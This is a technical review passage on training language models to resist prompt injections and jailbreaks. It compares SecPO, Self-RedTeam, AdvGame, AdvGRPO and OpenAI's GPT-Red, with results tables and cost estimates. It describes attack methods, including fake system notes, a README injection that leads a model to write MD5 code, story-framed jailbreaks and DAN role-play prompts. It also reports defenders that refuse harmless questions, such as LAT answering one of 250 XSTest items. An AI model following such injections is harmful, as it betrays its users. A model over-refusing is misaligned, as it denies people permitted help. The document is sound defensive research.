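A model facing a prompt injection should ignore the hidden instruction and carry on with the user's task, so a general habit of refusing would not help. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on injections written from fixed templates. On Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign held the success rate of stock injections to 1.8%, but three adaptive attacks succeeded 84.6% to 95.1% of the time.

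Chen and colleagues wanted stronger attacks during training. They judged that training an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the model would be almost infeasible outside the leading AI companies. The fastest gradient attacks on real tokens take about a minute of GPU time per example, and a continuous attack did not work in their trials. They chose search mostly for practical reasons, since they could run many queries to commercial language models at once. They did not train a model against a reinforcement-learned attacker to see which kind of attack gives more robustness.

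Their search is a version of PAIR and runs against the current state of the model:

1. Eight separate searches each start from a different template, such as a claim of authority or an urgent correction.
2. The model responds to each injection, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far the response follows it. The judge also suggests improvements.
3. An attacker model rewrites each injection using the recent attempts and the judge's comments.
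4. After 30 rounds, or 8 × 30 = 240 tries, the injection with the highest score goes into the training example.

In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers. The search produced a fake system note requiring an anagram of the word "fire" as a final "validation step". The correct output is only the program.

The attacker and judge are off-the-shelf models that are not trained during the run. They still adapt to the responses of the model being trained, so the attack keeps up as that model changes.

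### A loss with a better reference point

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another while keeping it close to the original model. Let r be the log-probability of the right response minus that of the response the attacker wants. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta-r_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

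where r_θ comes from the model in training, on the injected input, and r₀ comes from the original model. DPO computes r₀ on the injected input too. The original model is easily misled by injections, so this sets a low standard. SecPO computes r₀ on the clean input, where the original model has no injection to follow.

Suppose r₀ is −40 with the injection and 60 without it, and training has raised r_θ to 10. With β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, the DPO loss is −log σ(5), or about 0.007, and its gradient is close to zero. The SecPO loss is −log σ(−5), or about 5. For any one example, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, but here SecPO's is about 148 times as large. SecPO concentrates the training on examples where the injection strongly affected the original model.

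CAPO had already given its reference model the unattacked prompt in 2024, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that DPO training became unstable when the reference model received the attacked one. SecPO adds a justification specific to prompt injection. An ideal model would respond to an injected input as the original model responds to the clean one, and the clean input is available during training.

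### Separating the attacks from the loss

Chen and colleagues tested their models with three attacks not used in training. Genetic and TAP are search attacks with up to 800 tries per case. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. It trains a new attacker for each model under test and has ten tries per case. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 cases in which at least one try succeeded.

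| Model and training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed templates and DPO | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, searched attacks and DPO | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, searched attacks and SecPO | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fixed templates and DPO | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
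| Qwen3.6-27B, searched attacks and DPO | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, searched attacks and SecPO | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 |

On Llama, training on the searched attacks lowered Genetic's success rate by 60 points, and the new loss lowered it by another 17. On Qwen, the attacks lowered it by 33 points and the loss by 48. The attacks may have helped Qwen less because it trained on injections that the search had found against Llama.

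This split depends on the order of the changes. Chen and colleagues did not test a model trained with fixed templates and the SecPO loss against these three attacks, so it is unclear how much the loss would achieve alone. They tested that combination only on Qwen with stock injections. In AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use tools, SecPO lowered the injections' success rate from 2.2% to 0.7% without any searched attacks in training.

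The benefit of the searched attacks does not depend on either loss. Chen and colleagues also tried them in SecOPD, a training method that teaches a model from its own outputs. When they replaced SecOPD's original injections with the searched ones, Genetic's success rate on Qwen fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

Genetic and TAP resemble the training attack, since all three use a language model to revise injections after seeing their results. PISmith is a more independent test in principle, but its low success rates may partly reflect a weak attacker. After the Qwen model was trained on searched attacks with DPO, Genetic succeeded against it in 60.9% of cases and PISmith in only 6.5%. PISmith had 10 tries per case instead of 800, and reinforcement learning also works poorly when successes are rare, as Paulus and colleagues found. A robust model could stop such an attacker from learning while still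 having weaknesses that a longer search would find.

The training data contained simple instructions, but the protection carried over to agent tasks. On 80 AgentDojo cases, Genetic's success rate against Qwen fell from 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign to 8.8%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.6% to 17.2%. On 1,838 agent tasks with fixed injections, the rate fell from 45.9% to 7.6%. The attacks that still worked often presented the extra action as a step in the user's task. In one case, a project's README file said that the tests required new code using MD5, a weak method for computing short fingerprints of data. The model wrote the code and also completed the user's task.

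The models showed little sign of the loss of usefulness that affected CAT and MixAT. Llama's average score on six benchmarks went from 46.9% before training to 47.5% afterwards, and Qwen's went from 88.9% to 89.1%.

### Why continuous attacks failed against prompt injection

Before settling on search, Chen and colleagues tried a continuous attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injected input and used gradients to make the injected response more likely. They varied where the embeddings went and how many steps the attack took, and trained the model with DPO. The table gives the success rate of stock injections and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, both in percent:

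| Training attack | Stock injections | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text templates | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Random positions, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Random positions, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 |

None of the six continuous versions beat the fixed templates, and some badly damaged the model's general ability. This seems to contradict the jailbreak studies, where continuous attacks clearly helped.

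The conflict arises partly because the test uses stock injections, which closely resemble the fixed templates and so favour a model trained on them. Training on searched attacks with DPO did no better on this test. The injections succeeded 2.3% of the time on Llama, and on Qwen their success rate rose from 2.9% to 5.5%. But the same training made both models much more robust to adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on the six continuous versions, which might also be more robust than the stock test suggests.

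The loss might explain the damage to general ability, though the test does not. Standard DPO gives the attacked input to the reference model as well, an arrangement that Xhonneux and colleagues found unstable. CAT avoids this by using no reference model and training on ordinary questions, and CAPO avoids it by giving the reference model the unattacked prompt.

Defending against prompt injection may also be harder, because the model has to give a different correct answer each time and perturbed embeddings may disturb the information it needs. CAT can train a model to give the same short refusal to every attacked request, and a model that refuses too often still scores well on robustness.

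The attack budget is a weaker explanation, because CAT also uses ten steps. Doubling the steps from five to ten lowered the success rate in all three positions, so an even longer attack might have helped, but the longer attacks also did the most damage to MMLU-Pro scores. The form of the attack differs too. CAT slightly shifts the embeddings of existing tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues inserted new ones.

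The loss seems the most likely cause of the damage, because Xhonneux and colleagues had seen the same kind of training become unstable. A direct test would be to train a model with continuous attacks and the SecPO loss, then run Genetic on it.

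## Language models trained against a learning attacker

Several groups have trained language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters jointly with a learned attacker, and OpenAI has done so at the scale of a commercial product, although SecPO's developers considered joint training impractical for most groups. The groups' experiments test whether a language model gains more from an attacker that learns than from fixed prompts or a fixed attacker.

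### Training the attacker first

AdvPrompter, the suffix-writing attacker from 2024, was an early step. Paulus and colleagues trained one attacker against Vicuna-7b and another against Mistral-7b, and had each write 2,000 attacks. They then fine-tuned each chatbot to refuse the attacks written for it. The figures below are percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Chatbot | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success, six attempts | MMLU |
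|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, before | 43.3 | 81.8 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna-7b, after | 0.9 | 3.8 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7b, before | 58.7 | 93.3 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7b, after | 0.0 | 1.9 | 59.1 |

The attackers in this test had also written the training data. When Paulus and colleagues trained them further against the fine-tuned chatbots, the attackers found new attacks but were only about a third as successful as they had been against the original chatbots. The fine-tuning therefore gave some protection, but much less than the table suggests. The main experiments did not test the fine-tuned chatbots against any other kind of attack.

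They also did not test whether the chatbots had started refusing harmless requests, which MMLU does not measure. This is plausible, because every training example called for a refusal.

Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker and the chatbot one after the other, and suggested repeating the cycle as future work.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, trains both sides at once. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single network as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. A round of this self-play works as follows:

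1. The program picks a seed request, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless.
2. As the attacker, the model rewrites the seed. It tries to make a harmful request harder to recognise, or a harmless one look suspicious.
3. As the defender, the model replies to the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
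5. Reinforcement learning updates the network using the rewards from both roles.

The attacker rewrites only half the seeds, and the defender receives the rest unchanged.

The defender's main reward has two parts, one for avoiding harmful replies and one for refusing only when it should. If both parts have a size of 1, the totals are:

| Request | Reply | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
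| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of this total plus a reward for preserving the seed's intent. On an equal mix of requests, a defender that refused everything would average 1, while one that always responded correctly would average 2. The attacker can also gain reward by making harmless requests look dangerous, which gives the defender practice at distinguishing them from dangerous ones.

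Both roles also receive a reward for following a set format. Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for training one network on opposing goals. They add ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers, because self-play alone made the model worse at conversation.

Sharing one network has a drawback. In fewer than 10% of the saved versions of the Llama models, the attacker began refusing to write attacks, apparently because the defender's training had affected it.

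### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe if self-play reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. They assume that unsafe replies get a reward of −1, safe replies get at least 0, and refusing is always safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average reward to −1. Since the attacker cannot improve on its equilibrium strategy, the average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

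This argument works if the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Language models usually choose their replies at random from a range of possibilities. In that case, the argument only shows that the average reward is at least 0 for every prompt a:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,d)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

Here π_D is the defender's strategy, d is a reply and r is the reward. Suppose a refusal scores 0, a useful safe answer 1 and an unsafe answer −1. The attacker always sends a prompt for which refusal is the best reply, so the average reward is 0. On a second prompt, the defender gives a useful safe answer 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2. If the defender replies safely to everything else, this is an equilibrium, even though 40% of its replies to the second prompt are unsafe. The attacker would do worse by sending the second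 prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving its reply to a prompt the attacker never sends.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also point out that the guarantee holds only on average. They prove a stronger result for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe reply always exists and scores at least 0, every reply the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe.

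The stronger guarantee comes almost entirely from the definition, because a defender that gives the best possible reply to every prompt is safe whatever attacker it trained against. In practice, training covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the attacker has to find the ones that matter. The theorem does not show that a learned attacker finds them better than a search attack does.

The rewards in Self-RedTeam do not fully match the proof either. If the classifier labels a request as harmless but the reply as harmful, the defender loses 1 for harm and gains 1 for not refusing. With equal weights, the total is 0, but the proof requires a negative reward for an unsafe reply. "Safe" also means only that the classifier judges the reply safe.

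Liu and colleagues say the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and their experiments did not produce a fully safe defender. After self-play and fine-tuning, their largest model still gave harmful replies to 37.2% of the prompts in one set of jailbreaks.

### Self-play compared with fixed requests

The main control in Liu and colleagues' study is a defender trained by reinforcement learning on fixed requests, without an attacker. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first four columns give attack success rates in percent on sets of fixed jailbreak prompts. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The last two columns give the percentage of disguised harmless requests that the model answered and how often a judge preferred its answers to a stronger model's.

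| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2 | 16.9 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed requests | 51.4 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed requests and fine-tuning | 50.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and fine-tuning | 37.2 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

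Without fine-tuning, self-play gave much better protection than fixed requests, but both methods made the model's ordinary answers much worse. Fine-tuning restored their quality and reduced self-play's advantage.

The advantage also varied between tests. With fine-tuning, self-play beat the control on WildJailbreak for all five models, by 4.5 to 19.2 percentage points. On DAN, self-play was slightly worse for four of the five. WildJailbreak is the test most similar to the training, since its attacks are rewritten plain requests and the seeds came from the same dataset.

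The control was probably too weak to isolate the value of a learning attacker. The training requests that Liu and colleagues list are plain, although they call the control's prompts a static attack dataset, so the control seems to have trained without any disguised requests. Self-play generated disguised requests throughout training and also provided 50% more training examples. A fairer control would use a fixed copy of the model to rewrite the same seeds.

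Self-play also improved robustness to attacks that adapt to the model. For Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the success rate of PAIR, the search attack that keeps rewriting a request, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of AutoDAN, a genetic search unrelated to the gradient-guided attack of the same name, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. That of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%, or five requests out of 50. Liu and colleagues did not report these tests for the control, so the attacker's contribution is unclear.

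There is better evidence that a changing defender keeps the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of a sample of its attacks used the same strategy, putting the request into a detailed story. With self-play, the most common strategy accounted for 29.8%. They also calculated the effective number of strategies, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution of strategies in bits. An attacker that used four strategies equally often would have an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 with a fixed defender.

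### A comparison with a gradient method

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with latent adversarial training (LAT), which uses gradient attacks on the activations inside a model's layers. Of the comparisons in these studies, this is the closest to a direct one between a learned attacker and a gradient attack on a language model. The last two columns of the table again measure usefulness. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

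| Model and training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest questions answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 67.5 | 54.0 | 25.9 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAT | 13.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-play and fine-tuning | 19.2 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 94.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 86.4 | 39.0 | 27.8 | 94.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LAT | 22.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 55.2 | 32.2 |
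| Qwen2.5-7B, self-play | 33.4 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 94.8 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-play and fine-tuning | 48.4 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 96.4 | 35.8 |

LAT stopped more attacks on all three tests but refused far too often. The Llama model answered only one of the 250 XSTest questions, so some of its apparent robustness must come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

Self-play gave a better balance between safety and usefulness on Llama. The choice is less clear on Qwen. LAT had a much lower attack success rate there than self-play with fine-tuning and nearly the same win rate, but it refused almost half the XSTest questions. Self-play without fine-tuning came closer to LAT's robustness and answered most of these questions, but its win rate was very low.

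Liu and colleagues note that LAT is sensitive to settings such as which layers to attack, so better tuning might have reduced its refusals. The results therefore do not show which kind of attack is better for training. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods until they refused equally few harmless requests, then run new adaptive attacks against both.

### Separate attackers and defenders

Other studies use a separate network for each role. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe AdvGame, a method from Meta that updates an attacker and a defender together. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, since a user could prompt it to write them.

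AdvGame also avoids exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps the user nor safely redirects a harmful request. Instead, it rewards the attacker for getting a direct answer when the seed is harmful and for making the defender avoid the question when the seed is harmless. A judge model compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one, because judges tend to be more reliable at choosing between two options. An attack that changes the seed's meaning cannot beat one that preserves it.

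Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a study from Microsoft, train the two networks in turn. Their method, AdvGRPO, is based on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which produces several outputs for the same task and compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four attacks earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attack gets an advantage A of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes the successful one more likely. If all four fail with the same reward, the attacker learns nothing.

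To give the attacker a head start, Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained it against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that stayed fixed. On unfamiliar requests, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate with a single message rose from 23.3% to 79.1%. Other models whose refusals had been removed, but which had not been trained to attack, succeeded at most 22.5% of the time.

In joint training, the attacker and defender alternate every ten steps. A judge scores each reply to a harmful request for relevance (a), harmfulness (c) and detail (d), each from 0 to 10, and combines them as

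$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A relevant reply with scores of 10, 8 and 6 gives 0.7. The attacker is rewarded for a high score and for a coherent prompt that stays faithful to the request. The defender receives 1 − 𝒜. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and for these it is rewarded for relevant, detailed answers. A defender that refused everything would therefore lose half of the available reward.

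The method rescales each kind of reward before combining them, so that no single kind dominates the total. Suppose two attacks score 0.1 and 0 for success and 0.2 and 0.8 for prompt quality, which has half the weight. Adding the weighted scores directly gives 0.2 and 0.4, favouring the attack that failed. Rescaling each kind first changes the scores to 1 and −1 for success and −1 and 1 for quality. The totals are then 0.5 and −0.5, favouring the successful attack.

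All the defenders in the next table started from Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns show attack success rates, and the last two show the percentage of harmless requests answered. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame results from the AdvGame paper.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
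| No further training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

AdvGame had the lowest attack success overall, while AdvGRPO answered more of the XSTest questions. Both did better than Self-RedTeam on all four sets of attacks. But Liu and colleagues reported better results for Self-RedTeam on the same model, with attack success of 22.2% on DAN and 96.0% of XSTest questions answered, so this comparison may understate its performance. The tests also use fixed prompts, so they do not measure how well the defenders would resist a newly trained attacker.

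Training against the larger attacker produced a more robust defender, which suggests that attacker strength matters. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each setting only once, and that defender also refused more harmless requests.

The attacker's head start also seemed to help. Without it, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% over three runs, compared with 21.8% for the full method. This is weak evidence, because the results without a head start had a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The study includes no defender trained against a frozen attacker or a gradient attack.

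Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker also came to use only a narrow range of strategies. It put most requests into a thriller or crime story, which may explain why the defender remained fairly vulnerable to the role-play prompts in DAN. Rewarding less predictable wording made the attacks slightly more varied, but they still relied on much the same idea, and the attacker's success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against several defenders.

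### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI used several defenders to train GPT-Red, an attacker that looks mainly for prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a self-play loop in which the defenders carry out realistic tasks such as searching the web, reading email and writing code:

1. The program selects a task, a defender and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
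2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a web page or an email.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not control. These earn no reward.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
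6. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

A defender therefore cannot do well by abandoning every suspicious task. For jailbreaks, the loop uses a different reward, based on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then trying each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor at least some of them to particular defenders.

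The attacker also showed little sign of forgetting what it had learned. In a smaller self-play run, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender attacked that defender well but did worse against others.

### Trained attackers compared with frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with a smaller defender from the GPT-5 series. The task was to follow a developer's instructions even when a later message tried to override them. They trained the defender against three kinds of attacker:

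- a frozen language model that wrote attacks without testing them
- a frozen language model that could query the defender and revise its attacks
- an attacker that learned through self-play

The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out tests. This is the most direct evidence that an attacker's learning helps when training language models. The second attacker is a useful control because it adapts to the defender much as SecPO's search does, but its parameters never change. Its weaker result suggests that learning provides a benefit beyond that of repeated queries.

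However, the tests may have favoured self-play. Wallace and colleagues averaged results over six sets of direct prompt injections. Four came from trained attackers, a fifth mixed attacks from self-play, frozen attackers and repeated sampling, and the sixth was an outside collection written by people. A defender trained against a learned attacker would probably do better on attacks from similar models. The paper shows the difference as training curves without giving its size, so it is hard to judge how much the extra learning helps.

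The experiment is evidence for training against a learned attacker rather than a frozen one. It did not include a defender trained on gradient attacks, so it does not compare the learned attacker with the gradient methods that work best on embeddings.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. The process seems closer to AdvPrompter's two stages than to joint training. GPT-Red first learned by attacking earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues then ranked a set of its attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, used the weaker half in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning and kept the stronger half for testing.

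They also held out one dataset from each broad area of use and the whole area of coding agents. On the hardest held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. This shows that training on weaker attacks can protect against stronger ones and against attacks in unfamiliar tasks, although the protection was far from complete.

In a separate held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked several OpenAI models in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, and it could query each model and revise its attacks. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test did not include the protections that OpenAI uses around its models, so real attackers might succeed less often.

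Successive models differ in much more than their adversarial training. A more capable model may be better at recognising suspicious instructions, and OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. Measuring how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red's attacks would require a version of GPT-5.6 trained on everything except those attacks.

One of the largest reported gains has the same problem. Robustness to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had not been trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker, but it was also several versions older. The test attacks came from a trained attacker that specialised in this method, which GPT-Red also used.

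GPT-Red was also the main attacker used to test GPT-5.6. The test was adaptive because GPT-Red could query the model, but GPT-Red had learned its general approach against earlier models and had helped train GPT-5.6. The test therefore does not replace one that uses a new attacker trained from scratch against GPT-5.6.

Attacks written by people provide a more independent check. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the human-written dataset from the 2025 competition, once Wallace and colleagues had corrected one grading error. But these attacks targeted earlier models, so the result does not show how well GPT-5.6 would withstand people who could study its responses and try again.

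## What training costs with each kind of attack

Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI spent roughly as much computation on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. By contrast, a one-step gradient attack on embeddings only about doubles the computation needed for ordinary training. Whether a learned attacker saves computation depends on how much the attack it replaces would require, and on how many attacks it produces before it needs more training.

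### A simple cost model

Take one forward and backward pass of the model on a batch as the unit of cost. Ordinary training then costs 1 per batch, and training against a K-step gradient attack costs about K + 1. Joint training with a learned attacker costs about

$$1+G+mA$$

where G is the number of gradients the attacker needs from the model, m is the number of times the attacker network runs, and A is the cost of running and updating it once. The learned attacker is cheaper when G + mA is less than K. If it is as expensive to run as the model and needs one gradient, it adds 2 to the cost. That saves a lot compared with a ten-step attack and nothing compared with a two-step one.

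Sometimes developers train the attacker beforehand, at a one-off cost T. If a gradient or search attack costs s and the trained attacker produces one for ℓ, the training pays for itself after

$$N=\frac{T}{s-\ell}$$

attacks. The formula assumes that the attacks are equally useful and that the attacker does not go out of date. If the model changes, the attacker needs more training and T rises.

### Image classifiers

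Jiang and colleagues timed one pass through CIFAR-10 on a single 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics processor (GPU). The image-only attacker takes no gradient as input, so its time gives an estimate of about 1.8 for A, which the last column uses.

| Training | Seconds per pass through the data | Relative to ordinary training | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 106.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ten-step gradient attack | 1,310.8 | 12.3 | 11 |
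| Image-only attacker | 293.7 | 2.8 | – |
| One-gradient attacker | 617.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Two-gradient attacker | 805.1 | 7.6 | 6.5 |

The formula predicts training time fairly well for the gradient attack but underestimates it for the learned attackers that use gradients, so counting passes isn't enough and the time has to be measured. Training with these attackers is still much faster than with the ten-step attack. Over 100 epochs, these times come to about 17 hours with the one-gradient attacker and 22 with the two-gradient attacker, compared with 36 for the ten-step attack and 3 for ordinary training.

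These savings depend on the choice of ten steps. Each gradient step added about 120 seconds, so the one-gradient attacker took about as long as four steps and the two-gradient attacker about as long as six. A three-step attack would have taken about 468 seconds, less than either. Gradient training on text often uses only two or three steps, and FreeLB reduces the computation for those steps by reusing their gradients. An attacker network for embeddings would therefore have to be much smaller, relative to the model, to save any time.

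The image-only attacker was the fastest of the three, but the classifier it trained had almost no robustness.

On CIFAR-100, training with the two-gradient attacker took 824.7 seconds, compared with 1,354.8 seconds for the ten-step attack. The time saving is better established than the gain in robustness, because there are doubts about Jiang and colleagues' gradient baselines.

### Translation models

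Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant found that doubly adversarial training took 3.5 times as long as ordinary training on the large WMT17 dataset, while their learned generator, MAG, took 1.5 times as long. On the small IWSLT14 dataset, ordinary training took about 3 hours on one V100, an older data-centre GPU. MAG took 5 hours and doubly adversarial training took 12.

Much of this difference probably comes from the two large language models in doubly adversarial training rather than from the gradient. MAG uses one small generator for both languages, with layers half as wide as the translator's. A gradient attack that took its candidate words from a similarly small model would take less compute, and a one-step attack on the embeddings would need no language model. The measurements therefore show only that MAG is faster than one elaborate gradient method, as implemented by MAG's own developers.

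MAG increased training time by only half, although training on both the original and the altered sentences should at least double the translator's work. The GPUs may have had spare capacity that the larger batches used. Training might slow down more for a bigger translator that already kept its GPUs busy.

### One-off training and the cost of each attack

A trained attacker can be very fast. Xu and colleagues report that their generator took an average of 0.03 seconds to attack a review on a V100, compared with 0.3 seconds for HotFlip, 1 second for TextFooler and 1.2 seconds for TYC. The comparison is reasonably fair because they had tuned the attacks to similar strength, but the times exclude training the generator.

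The generator saves 0.27 seconds per attack compared with HotFlip, so it takes about 13,300 attacks to make up for each hour spent training it. Attacking all 407,298 training reviews once would take HotFlip about 34 hours and the generator about 3.4. The generator would therefore save time if its training took less than about 30 hours. Recomputing the attacks on every pass through the data would increase the saving, provided the generator remained effective as the classifier changed.

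The same distinction matters for AdvPrompter, the attacker that writes suffixes for harmful requests. Paulus and colleagues report that it is about 800 times faster than earlier methods. They apply this figure to both the trained attacker and the search that produces its training examples, but it fits only the trained attacker, which writes a suffix in 1 to 2 seconds. GCG and AutoDAN take about 21 to 23 minutes per request, roughly 600 to 1,400 times as long.

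The search cannot be 800 times faster than the older methods if the reported training time is right. Training against a chatbot with 7 billion parameters took 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100 GPUs. In that time the search ran ten times on each of 312 requests, so each search took about 19 seconds, including the updates to the attacker. That is roughly 70 times faster than the older methods. The number of candidates also suggests a smaller speedup. Paulus and colleagues compare 48 candidates per token with AutoDAN's 2,048, which is about 40 times fewer. But the full search extends four suffixes at once, so it tests up to 192 candidates per token, only about 11 times fewer than AutoDAN.

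For adversarial training, the total time matters more than the time per suffix. Training the attacker and having it write the 2,000 suffixes used to defend each chatbot would take about 17 hours, compared with roughly 700 to 760 hours to optimise them one at a time. This is about a 40-fold saving in elapsed time, and the attacker becomes faster overall, including its training, after about 45 suffixes. If the older methods ran on a single GPU, the saving in GPU-hours would be about half as large.

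The trained attacker may need ten attempts to match a separately optimised suffix, but even these take only 10 to 20 seconds in total. Using a single fixed suffix also spreads the computing time over many requests. GCG and AutoDAN took about 6 hours to find one, which could then be added to any request with no further computation. However, a fixed suffix is of little use for training, because the model would see the same attack every time.

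### A search for every training example

Chen and colleagues estimate that each gradient attack on real tokens takes one GPU-minute. At that rate, one attack on each of SecPO's 19,157 training examples would take about 319 GPU-hours. The whole search-based run, including training the model, took 288 GPU-hours (18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs).

This difference is not large. Eight of the 16 GPUs ran the model during the search, using 144 GPU-hours, and the other eight trained it. The training GPUs were probably idle much of the time while they waited for attacks, because training a model more than three times as large on the saved attacks took only 56 GPU-hours. Using gradient attacks might therefore have brought the total to about 375 GPU-hours or less. The estimate of a minute per attack is also approximate, and it doesn't account for whether a gradient attack would be as strong as the best of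 240 searched ones.

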